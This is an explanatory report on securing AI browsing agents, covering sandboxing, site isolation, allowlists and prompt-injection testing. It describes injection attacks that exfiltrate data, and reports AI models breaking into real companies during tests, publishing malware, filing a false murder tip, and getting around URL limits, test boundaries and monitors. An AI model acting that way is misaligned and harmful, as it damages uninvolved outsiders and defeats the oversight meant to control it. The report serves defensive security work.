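A run leaves behind cookies, downloads and perhaps text that an attacker planted. If the next run reuses them, a hostile page visited in one run can affect the next. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more notes and memory between sessions, because an agent rereads a planted instruction each time it starts. Starting each run from a clean copy of the environment limits the damage to one task.

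Isolating each run also makes test results more reliable. In one OpenAI exercise, the agent has to type and save a note. The program will not start if the note already exists, because a note left over from an earlier successful run could make a failed run look like a pass.

Developers should delete the environment after failed runs too, but this doesn't remove everything. Screenshots saved on the host computer remain, as do the agent's conversations, which many AI companies store in the user's account. The website may also keep the login session open until it expires or someone logs out, so a stolen cookie can still work after the browser is deleted.

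### Accounts and other people's websites

A sandbox protects the computer the agent runs on, but not the accounts the agent is logged in to or other people's websites. Even in a perfectly isolated virtual machine, an agent can delete the user's email, because the messages are on the mail company's servers and the agent's request carries a valid login cookie. It can also fill a shop's enquiry form with junk.

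Protecting accounts requires isolating websites from each other as well as isolating the machine. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy, the browser rule that keeps sites apart, to AI agents. In early 2026, browsers were far from doing this.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents. They made small websites on two domains, with pages listing animals that a person called Alice liked. One page mentioned cats and embedded a frame (a page within a page) from the other domain that mentioned horses. They then asked each agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read across the boundary between the two domains. They tested by hand in January and February, retried each failed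 request at least three times, and counted a behaviour if they saw it once.

ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet read the frame from the other domain. Brave's Leo, Microsoft Edge with Copilot and Firefox's AI Mode did not read frames at all, even from the same site. Firefox was the most restrictive, passing the model only the outer page's text when the user clicked a button to summarise it. Copilot was the only agent that read tabs from different sites without asking permission.

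An attacker can steal data through an agent that reads across sites if the agent also follows instructions on the page and can send text out. The researchers demonstrated this by asking Atlas to summarise a page that contained planted instructions. Atlas included text from an embedded frame on another domain in its summary, then typed the summary into a form on the page, which submitted automatically. The attack also worked in reverse, with the embedded frame taking text from the page around it. This version is more worrying because sensitive sites often refuse to be embedded in other pages, while many sites carry third-party adverts.

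The other three agents, in Chrome, Claude and Comet, refused a simple planted instruction. The paper shows that the separation between sites in those browsers depended on the model's refusal, and people regularly find new ways past such refusals. It does not show a working theft from any of the three, since the researchers were studying the browsers' design and did not try harder instructions. Claude for Chrome could also run its own code inside any page. Atlas and Claude for Chrome could read passwords that the screen showed as dots, which is a good reason for a password manager to clear the fields after a failed login.

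The researchers gave all seven companies more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers called thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the paper appeared, though a later University of Washington press release lists Perplexity as having declined. OpenAI's objection is partly fair, because the planted instructions were a simplified stand-in for a real attack, but it does not address the browser's failure to keep the two sites apart.

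The team presented the work at a workshop in April 2026. Gifts from Microsoft paid for part of the research, although the paper reports that Copilot could freely access tabs. The paper advises users to avoid these browsers for now, and Kohlbrenner said in the press release that they "aren't ready for the public". Several of the products have changed since the tests, so the list of four describes them as of early 2026.

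Better separation seems possible with little loss of speed or ability. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes SOPGuard, which enforces the same-origin policy on the agent in BrowserOS, an open-source browser. It eliminated violations on a benchmark the same team had built, with no significant loss of ability on web tasks, and added 2% to 6% to the running time. In Chrome, Google limits the agent to sites relevant to its task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how Chrome determines which sites are relevant, or whether a hostile page could influence the decision.

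### Tests that were supposed to be offline

A sandbox can also fail because nobody checked that it was closed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left a sealed test environment and reached another company's systems. The disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

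Each test told Claude to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information, so the models were not browsing the web for a user. The prompt said that everything was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the internet connected. The models had not escaped from anything, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point.

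In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not get into its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran during the hour or so it was online. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real. The two victims that Anthropic had contacted by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

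Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a group of transcripts that also had internet access. In August, those transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that few other developers could search on that scale. Small teams could not, so it is more important for them to check the connection beforehand.

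In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. In September it withdrew part of that judgement, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now says the models showed biased reasoning, reading the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and were reckless in pursuing a task. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly kept going and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

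In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to apply to ordinary use because the test pushed the models towards bad behaviour and they correctly identified the setting as fake. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

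Anthropic still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. But a model that can rationalize away evidence will not reliably notice that its sandbox is connected to the internet.

### Anthropic's practices from August 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) sets out practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic follows them internally too. They do not apply to customers who use Claude with its normal safeguards, but developers of browsing agents can adopt most of them.

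Tests run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection is to the model, and the access keys for it stay outside the sandbox. A browsing agent needs the web, so the nearest equivalent is a network that blocks every address except the few the task requires.

The testers verify this configuration before every evaluation. Before a large series of runs, they also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. They check that the task is solvable, because a model given an impossible task tends to look for other routes. Two of the July incidents began this way, when Claude could not reach its intended target. The developer of the price prototype can write a simple version of the connection check in a few lines of code. Before the agent starts, a script inside the container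 tries to connect to an unlisted website and a machine on the office network. If either connection succeeds, the run does not begin.

Each prompt states which targets and actions are allowed, and phrases the limits as instructions. Anthropic's example is "You should not access the internet" in place of "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies, but the statement becomes false and the model may treat the real websites it finds as part of the simulation. There is some evidence that this helps, as Opus 4.7 attacked the real company much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

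An instruction still gives weaker protection than a closed network. In a separate July test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in the institute's follow-up experiments, the model often continued even after learning that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

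The last practice is live monitoring, in which a program given the permitted scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run and alerts a person if the model goes outside that scope. For its own tests, Anthropic built a monitor that blocks suspicious actions before they happen, and its September assessment found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents. An older monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated also misled the monitor. It flagged about half when Anthropic hid the model's reasoning and left only the prompts, actions and results.

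## Limiting prototypes to public, non-sensitive websites

Keeping a prototype on public websites protects the user's accounts, which a sandbox leaves exposed, because the agent never logs in to them. This restriction does much less to protect other people's websites.

### Willison's three conditions

The main argument for the limit comes from Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison warns that an attacker can steal a user's data through any agent that combines three things:

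- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry the data away

An email assistant usually has all three, and so does the price prototype once someone connects a mailbox to it. Willison lists 17 cases of this kind of theft between April 2023 and June 2025, in products that include ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could be sent out.

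A browsing agent can't easily be stopped from sending data out, because every page it opens involves a request to someone's server, and that request can carry data. It can't avoid untrusted content either, since its job is to read strangers' pages. Access to private data is therefore the only one of the three conditions that a developer can remove and still have a browsing agent.

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a successful attack on OpenAI's Operator that began when a user asked it to investigate an issue report on GitHub. The report was public, so an attacker could plant instructions in it. These sent Operator to Hacker News, a discussion site where the user was logged in, to find the user's private email address. Operator then passed the address to a site the attacker controlled. Without the Hacker News login, Operator could not have found the address there, even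 if it had followed every instruction.

The limit therefore works even when the model fully follows injected instructions, which is not true of training or filters. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of products that claim to catch 95% of injections, because in web security that is a failing grade. An attacker can keep trying after a blocked attempt. The limit also prevents most of the damage from the agent's own mistakes, since the agent has no mailbox to delete or saved card to charge.

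An agent without logins can still have access to private data. The user's request may mention a home address or an illness, the agent may keep notes from earlier tasks, and someone may have left a private file in the sandbox. Planted text can also make the agent's answer wrong, for example by making a price-comparison prototype wrongly report that a rival seller is out of stock. Willison's argument covers only data theft, and an agent with no private data can still send false statements to strangers.

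### Four classes of page

A page is public if anyone can open it without an account. A public page can still be sensitive because of the data it holds or what happens when someone acts on it. For example, a police tip form needs no login and displays no secrets, but a false entry can waste detectives' time.

| Class of page | Examples | What can still go wrong | Sensible rule for a prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
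| Read-only public pages | An encyclopedia article, a museum's opening hours | The agent misreads the page or believes something false on it | Allow |
| Public pages with forms or user-written content | Product reviews, a forum thread, a shop's enquiry form | Strangers plant instructions, or the agent sends junk to real people | Allow reading, block submissions |
| Logged-in accounts | Webmail, a shopping account, a work chat | The agent leaks messages, sends or deletes things, or spends money | Use only test accounts with invented contents |
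| Regulated data on health, finance or government matters | A patient portal, a bank account, a tax return | The same harms, often harder to undo, plus legal duties for whoever handles the data | Keep out, and practise on a mock-up |

One website often has pages in several classes. GitHub hosts public issue reports and private code, and a tax office publishes its opening hours on the same site as its tax forms. A developer should classify the individual pages the agent will use. It is also sensible to treat any form that submits information to an official process as if it were in the last row, even if it requires no login.

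The price prototype falls in the second class because shops publish reviews. Restricting it to pages in the first class would exclude most of the planted text but also most of the shops, so a developer would probably accept the reviews and block the forms.

### Why "read-only" is hard to enforce

The obvious way to make an agent read-only is to filter its requests by type. Browsers mostly use GET requests to fetch pages and POST requests to submit data, so a program can allow GET requests and block POST requests.

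GET requests can still send data out. When someone searches an online shop for a kettle, the word "kettle" usually appears in the address that the browser requests, and the shop's server can record it. An address can carry a password-reset code in the same way. In July 2026 Willison described an attack on Claude's page-fetching tool, which can follow links on pages it has already visited. A hostile site used those links to extract a user's name, home city and employer through page requests alone, without Claude submitting a form.

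Some GET requests also change things. Web standards reserve GET for requests that change nothing, but nobody enforces this. Some unsubscribe links take effect as soon as the browser opens them. A click on a sponsored listing may cost the advertiser money, and the price prototype will encounter many sponsored listings.

Refusing every POST request also blocks harmless ones, because some sites use POST for searches or to load their prices. The developer then has to allow exceptions after checking what each request does on that site, so in practice "read-only" means a short list of checked requests.

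### Allowlists and blocklists

An agent with a blocklist can visit any site not on the list, while an agent with an allowlist can visit only the sites listed. Products used across the whole web tend to rely on blocklists, which are rarely complete. Anthropic says it has probably not captured every site in the categories it blocks, and asks users to report omissions. A prototype that needs to visit only four shopping sites can use an allowlist instead.

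The simplest place to check the allowlist is at navigation, when the agent tries to open an address. This takes only a few lines of code, but they can be wrong, as the flaw in Browser Use's allowlist shows. Even a correct check has gaps, because an agent can reach a page without requesting its address. When Meng and colleagues stopped Browser Use from opening Hacker News directly, the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

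A permitted page can also redirect the browser to another site automatically, as link-shortening services do. The program has to check the address again after each page loads, but by then the browser has already sent the request and any data in it.

Embedded content bypasses the navigation check. A shop's page may include images, scripts and frames from many other companies, which the browser fetches without any request from the agent. An image's address can carry data out, and a frame can hold planted instructions, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated in their attack on ChatGPT Atlas.

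A network check handles redirects and embedded content better because it works outside the browser. All traffic from the sandbox goes through a proxy, a program that forwards permitted connections and blocks others. If a redirect leads to an unlisted server, the connection fails. But encryption normally hides everything except the server's name from the proxy, so it can detect that the agent is connected to a shop but not whether the agent is reading a price or filling in the enquiry form. It also can't identify which account on a permitted service receives the data. Files left Anthropic's virtual machine this way, through Anthropic's own servers.

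Network allowlists also grow as developers add addresses to make pages work, and each added address is another place that data could go. Amazon loads product pictures from separate addresses, so an agent restricted to amazon.com would see pages without them. The sample list that Meng and colleagues give for Amazon therefore permits its image servers, and it permits its advertising servers too.

The most precise check uses a program inside the browser to examine each web request before encryption, when its full address and contents are visible. The program must then be able to interpret each request.

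### ceLLMate's rules for single requests

Meng and colleagues built ceLLMate, a Chrome extension that checks every web request from an agent's browser. They chose to check requests rather than clicks because a click at a given point on the screen may open an email or delete it, depending on what the page shows there. The effect of a request is much clearer. For example, on GitLab, a service for storing and sharing code, one particular POST request always adds an SSH key, a credential that lets its holder into the account.

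ceLLMate relies on an "agent sitemap", a list that matches a site's requests with plain actions such as viewing a cart, changing it or placing an order. The researchers want websites to publish these lists themselves. Each rule then allows an action, denies it, or allows it under a condition, such as an order total of no more than $50. The extension reads the total from the checkout page before it lets the order through. An agent could get round that rule by placing two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can also count orders.

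A language model predicts from the user's request which sites the task needs and picks the smallest sufficient set of ready-made rules for each site, so users don't have to write any. Its only inputs are the request and the rules, so text on a web page can't influence its selection. The user confirms the selection, which then stays fixed for the session. The extension blocks requests to unrelated sites, and a task that names no site gets no access.

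The researchers tested whether models chose the right rules separately from whether the blocking worked. To test the choice of rules, they adapted 209 tasks on shopping, travel and code-hosting sites, and two of them labelled the smallest set of rules each task required. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 chose exactly that set in 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of site. They did worse when they also had to fill in a value such as a maximum price. Of the 32 shopping tasks that required this, Gemini got 26 entirely right, GPT-5.1 got 27 and Claude got 31. Some mistakes gave the agent too little access and others gave it too much. Newer models would probably do better.

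To test blocking, the researchers wrote 12 scripts that behaved like an agent that had already been hijacked on GitLab and tried to steal access tokens, delete projects or add the attacker to a project. The rules allowed only reading and writing issue reports, and the ceLLMate extension blocked all 12 attacks. It increased the time for a sequence of 11 page visits from 13.9 seconds to between 14.9 and 16.0 seconds, or by 7% to 15%. Agents usually spend much longer than that waiting for the model.

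All 12 attacks required an action that the rules forbade, so this result shows that the extension enforces its rules, but not how much harm an attacker could do with permitted actions. The researchers left out the benchmark's Reddit scenarios, in which the attacker mostly wants the agent to post phishing or harassing comments, because posting a comment is a legitimate action and ceLLMate doesn't judge what the comment contains. It also doesn't track whether a request contains data that the agent read elsewhere, and it doesn't inspect WebSockets, a type of live connection that many sites use for updates.

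The biggest practical obstacle to using ceLLMate is that it needs sitemaps. The researchers wrote the GitLab sitemap by hand, covering 51 functions, and a gap in a sitemap leaves the agent with no more protection than it has today. A prototype developer can still use the approach for four shops, which need only a few rules. The program would allow product pages and searches, and refuse any request that submits something.

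### Claude's actions on public websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed cases in which Claude had acted wrongly on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Its report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), withholds the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

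In the best-known case, at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved homicides. Claude was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carrying them out. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reproduces the message, whose supposed author recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal, and Claude left the name and contact fields blank.

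Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. A careful developer might write almost the same rules for a prototype on public sites, and Claude arguably broke none of them. A false murder tip could count as "destructive", but a model could easily take that word to mean deleting things. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone, but says its view may change.

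The police system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to homicide investigators. Officials didn't explain why, so it is hard to know whether the filter would catch a similar message. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and then stopped the automated test. Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police, who had not known about the tip, called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

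Claude also submitted real government forms. In one evaluation, an unreleased research model had a practice copy of a form to fill out. The copy failed to load, or the model accidentally closed it, and the model submitted the real form. In another, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission but submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

In other cases, models got around a barrier. Claude Mythos Preview hit an error while using a university's public analysis tool. It found a flaw in the server's software, used it to run commands on the server, and finished the calculations. Claude Mythos 5 twice reached public records that normally cost money, once from a local government's property map during an evaluation and once from a state agency's database while working for an Anthropic researcher. Both websites were sending working access codes to visitors'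 browsers, and the model used those codes to query the data directly.

Several models, including Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5, used link-shortening services to get around URL length limits in Anthropic's own page-fetching tools, though no attacker had asked them to. Those limits exist partly to hinder injection attacks, presumably because a short URL can't carry much stolen data.

Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task. Many of the cases began with an unclear or impossible task. The Philadelphia tip doesn't fit this description well, because Claude could finish that task as given, but the instructions left out the relevant rule.

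Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the break-ins it disclosed in July and September. That seems fair for the shortened links and the unpaid records, but the Philadelphia police saw the tip as serious even though their safeguards had limited the damage. Anthropic's assessment covers only the cases it has found so far, and the company expects to disclose more as it searches further transcripts.

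In response, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. An earlier suspension had covered only cybersecurity tests and some others it considered high-risk. Anthropic also dropped some public benchmarks, moved others offline and restricted what Claude can do with its web tools. It is fixing or removing training exercises that encourage Claude to get around restrictions. In the report, Anthropic announced no change to web access in customers' products.

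New safeguards that detect and block such actions now run in most of Anthropic's evaluations and internal agent use. They blocked every reported case when the company replayed those cases, but known cases are easier to catch than new ones. For example, the blocking monitor that Anthropic described in August checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. Filling in a tip form involves neither if the test is meant to run on the live web.

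### Harm to the people behind a public page

The public-sites rule protects the user well. In the October cases, Anthropic knows of no customer data or internal company systems that were at risk. But the cases burdened a police department, a university and several government offices, none of which had agreed to take part in a test.

Developers can protect such outsiders by restricting what the agent does as well as where it goes. The most useful rule is to block form submissions everywhere except on sites the developer owns. If the program enforced it, this rule would have blocked the murder tip and the government forms. It might not have stopped Claude from using the university's server or the paid records, because it was mainly trying to fetch results there. For those cases, developers also need to limit which addresses the agent may request and instruct it to stop and report when it can't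 do a task.

A person should also choose the sites. Haiku 4.5 reached the police page because a program picked pages at random, and a person listing harmless sites would almost certainly have left it out. Reading the logs the same day also helps. Anthropic took ten weeks to find the false tip, which a small team running a few dozen tasks could have found in minutes.

### Vendors' rules on sensitive sites

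Companies that sell browsing agents can't limit their customers to public pages, because people want help with email and shopping. Instead, they restrict particular kinds of sites and actions, and rely on advice to users for much of the rest.

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends against using the extension on sensitive sites and strongly advises against using it for financial accounts, legal documents, medical information, work accounts that hold sensitive company data, or sites with other people's personal information. It suggests a separate browser profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts, and tells people to avoid unfamiliar sites and sites where unknown users post content.

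The blocked categories are much narrower. Claude can't open adult sites or known piracy sites, and it asks permission before opening financial ones. Anthropic also prohibits it from trading stocks, bypassing CAPTCHAs, entering sensitive data and gathering facial images. The guide mentions no special prompt for webmail or a patient portal, so the user's caution matters more there.

The extension is off by default for organisations that have switched on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Even after an owner enables it, it can't open any site until the owner permits specific sites or changes the default policy. Anthropic's business associate agreement, the contract under which it handles health data, doesn't cover the extension. Anthropic tells other organisations that handle sensitive data to use a restrictive allowlist, but they have to set it up themselves.

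Anthropic's guide tells people to start with "simple tasks like research or form-filling", a tip that looks questionable after October. Filling in a form may be easy for the model, but it is also how an agent on a public page affects strangers. The guide also says that users remain responsible for whatever Claude publishes, sends or buys for them, and for following each site's terms.

Other vendors remove different parts of Willison's combination. Brave's separate profile and the single page of text that Firefox's AI Mode received in early 2026 both limit the private data the agent can reach. Google's Chrome distinguishes between sites the agent may only read and sites where it may also act, which limits where it can send data. Meng and colleagues consider those two modes too coarse, because permission to act on a shop's site covers both browsing the cart and paying. OpenAI's sample app comes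 closest to the rule for prototypes. It warns against use in authenticated, financial or medical environments, and the warning also applies to code that developers are still experimenting with.

### Tests on public sites and logged-in accounts

A developer who tests only on public sites learns little about how the agent will behave in a real account. Public pages rarely allow destructive actions, such as deleting a year of messages, and they contain no private data to leak. In the Comet audit, the planted instructions led the assistant to send out the user's Gmail. In a browser with no logins, the same page could at worst have produced a strange summary, and a tester might have recorded a pass. Meng and colleagues complain that most benchmarks for browsing agents have a similar limitation, because they consist of read-only tasks without a logged-in session, although people use these agents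 in browsers where they are logged in to many accounts.

The objection is correct, but it justifies adding a stage of testing before release, not starting with real accounts. In that stage, the developer can fill dummy accounts with invented messages and let the agent work there. Putting a fake reset code in the mailbox makes theft easy to spot, because the code should never appear in a request to another site. Developers can sometimes run the whole service themselves. For example, GitLab is open source, so a team can install its own copy, fill it with made-up projects, and let the agent delete them.

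Dummy accounts are an imperfect substitute for real ones. A new mailbox with forty messages is much tidier than one with fifteen years of letters from relatives, banks and schools, and an agent may make mistakes in the older mailbox that it would not make in the new one. Models may also notice that the contents are invented and behave differently. An agent using a dummy account on a live service can still email real people, and some sites forbid fake accounts or automated visits.

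Testing an agent on a copy of a website is safe only if the agent can't reach the original. Anthropic's research model lost its copy of the government form and submitted the real one. The developer should block the real site at the network during the test and have the program end the run if the copy fails to load.

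## Testing for prompt injection and mistakes before release

Before release, developers can test an agent in a practice mailbox or a copy of an online shop, where its failures harm no one. They attack the agent, give it tasks it could easily get wrong, and count the failures.

### How an injection test works

An injection test needs a harmless task, a planted instruction, and a rule for deciding whether the attack worked. For the price prototype, the task might be to find the cheapest kettle in the four shops. The tester adds a customer review telling AI agents that one shop has sold out. The attack succeeds if the results file lists that shop as out of stock. For the version with a mailbox, the attack succeeds if the review causes the agent to take the fake reset code out of the practice mailbox.

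The scoring rule can be tricky to write because the tester has to decide beforehand whether it counts as a successful attack if the agent opens the attacker's link and then stops, or obeys the planted text and warns the user afterwards. Checking what happened on the site is also safer than relying on the agent's account of it. *WebTrap Park* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes test pages that record the agent's clicks and typed text, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match its actions. In an older test, Anthropic used a model as the judge. It later switched to a more capable judge and had people review the successful attacks, which reduced false alarms.

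The page around an attack also matters, because a model or a filter can easily spot a planted sentence on a nearly blank page. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) therefore hides its attacks in realistic page code with about as much distracting material as a real site has. It uses attacks that could change what an agent does, not only what it writes. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, is a co-author.

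### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants. It depends on which attempts the tester counts. If a tester plants 100 attacks, and the agent encounters 60 of them and obeys 6, the rate is 6% of the planted attacks or 10% of those the agent encountered.

The 6% figure is closer to what a user would experience, but the 10% figure is a better measure of how well the agent resists attacks. An agent that gets lost on the first page will encounter few attacks and look safe by the first measure. Anthropic's browser results mostly use the second measure. In its August 2026 test, Claude Opus 4.5 encountered fewer attacks than newer models did, but obeyed the largest share of those it encountered.

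A tester can also count the scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds, instead of counting successful attempts. In the tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the attacker gets ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Without added safeguards, the older Opus 4.8 obeyed 31.5% of the attempts, but at least one attempt worked in 81 of the 129 scenarios, or 63%. The scenario figure is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying, for example by sending a user several emails.

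Companies don't agree on what to report. VentureBeat (2026) compared the safety documents that four of them had published by the spring. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, where higher is better, for known attacks that arrive through connected services. Google gave no figure for its Gemini 3 models. Meta reported that its defences cut the rate of successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public benchmark of 97 tasks. Anthropic has also published a rate of 17.6%, for Opus 4.5 in a browser, but it isn't comparable with Meta's figure.

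### Google's synthetic web

Google tests Chrome's browsing agent, called auto browse, on thousands of actions across hundreds of websites. Doing that on the live web would be irresponsible, because the agent could harm real sites, and the results would be hard to repeat because the web keeps changing. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, published in November 2026, explains how its engineers replaced the web with a synthetic one. A test runs as follows:

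1. The agent receives an ordinary request, such as downloading the latest episode of a podcast from YouTube. The request contains no address, so the model has to work out where to go.
2. The agent opens YouTube's real address in a copy of Chrome that runs inside a gVisor sandbox.
3. The sandbox catches the connection before it reaches the internet and sends it to a proxy on the same machine. The proxy returns a generated version of the site.
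4. The proxy creates a security certificate for that site on the spot. Chrome normally refuses this kind of interception, because criminals use it to impersonate websites. Google's engineers control the sandbox, so they can set the browser inside it to trust the proxy's certificates.
5. After the run, the environment returns to its starting state.

AI agents build most of the websites. A person describes what a user should be able to do, and one agent turns that into a specification. For a shop, this might include product filters, a cart that keeps its contents, coupon codes and a checkout. A second agent writes the code. Others then test the site in a browser, clicking and typing as a visitor would, and report faults until the second agent has fixed them. Some fixes introduce new faults, so the testing agents repeat their checks several times.

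Because Google runs the server, it can plant an attack in any part of a page and at any step of a task. The attack can be in text, an image, an ARIA label (a description in the page's code that screen readers speak aloud), or WebMCP (a way for sites to offer functions directly to agents). For example, a tester could leave the first two pages of a checkout clean and plant an instruction on the third.

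The design also prevents accidents like Claude's with the government form, because the real address still leads to the proxy even if one of Google's generated sites breaks.

A synthetic web is a good way to check that a new version of an agent still resists known attacks. It is probably a poor way to discover new ones, because it contains only what its makers thought of. A small team can build a basic version with saved pages from its four shops, a proxy and a blocked internet connection.

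### Models that notice a test

Google's engineers found that a web address that names a sandbox, or a site that feels half finished, makes the model suspect it is being tested, and it may then act differently. Google therefore did not put all its test sites under one address of its own, though that would have been much simpler.

A model that suspects it is being tested may refuse a planted instruction that it would obey on a real page, which makes the agent look safer than it is. It may also do things that it would avoid if it thought the situation was real, which makes the agent look less safe. In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude kept attacking real companies partly because its prompt had described everything as simulated.

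Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Opus 5 had voiced such suspicions less often than its predecessors, but when Anthropic examined its internal activity, it found cases where the model seemed to be taking a grader into account without mentioning one.

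### Anthropic's results from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has published more figures on browser attacks than its competitors. It changed the test several times, so the figures do not form a single trend.

The first set of results came with the August 2025 pilot of Anthropic's Chrome extension. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* describes 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, in which Claude could act without asking the user for approval. Without safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email that appeared to come from an employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them. New safeguards reduced the overall success rate to 11.2%. In a smaller set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as hidden form fields, they reduced it from 35.7% to zero. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate".

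In November 2025 Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 against a stronger attacker, a program that combined many techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. The model obeyed 8.0% of the attacks it saw with no safeguards and 7.6% with the safeguards from the pilot, which had more than halved the rate of successful attacks in August. Improved safeguards reduced the rate to 1.4%. Anthropic wrote that a rate of about 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

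By August 2026, no attack in that series of tests succeeded against the newer models Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, even without added safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Anthropic retired the tests because they could no longer show which model was better, and replaced them with stronger attacks written by professional red-teamers (people paid to attack a system).

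An attack success rate depends on the attackers as much as on the agent. Without safeguards, Opus 4.5 obeyed 17.6% of the attacks it encountered on the new test, and with the best safeguards of November 2025 it obeyed 16.7%. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had reported 1.4% for the same model with improved safeguards. Some settings had changed, including how long the model could reason and how Anthropic judged success, but stronger attacks probably explain most of the twelvefold difference.

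Without safeguards, Opus 5 obeyed 3.8% of the attacks. Anthropic then added probes that scan each page or email for likely injections and warn Claude about them. It also added a classifier that compares each action Claude is about to take with what the user asked for, and blocks the action if they don't match. With both safeguards running, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

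Much of this resistance came from the safeguards. In the July tests for the Opus 5 system card, 29.7% of injection attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 without them, compared with 0.93% against the smaller Sonnet 5, so a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to fool. With the safeguards on, no attempts succeeded against either model. VentureBeat warns that developers who build their own agents by calling the model directly do not get the full set of protections in Anthropic's products. For them, the 3.8% rate for Opus 5 is a better starting estimate than zero.

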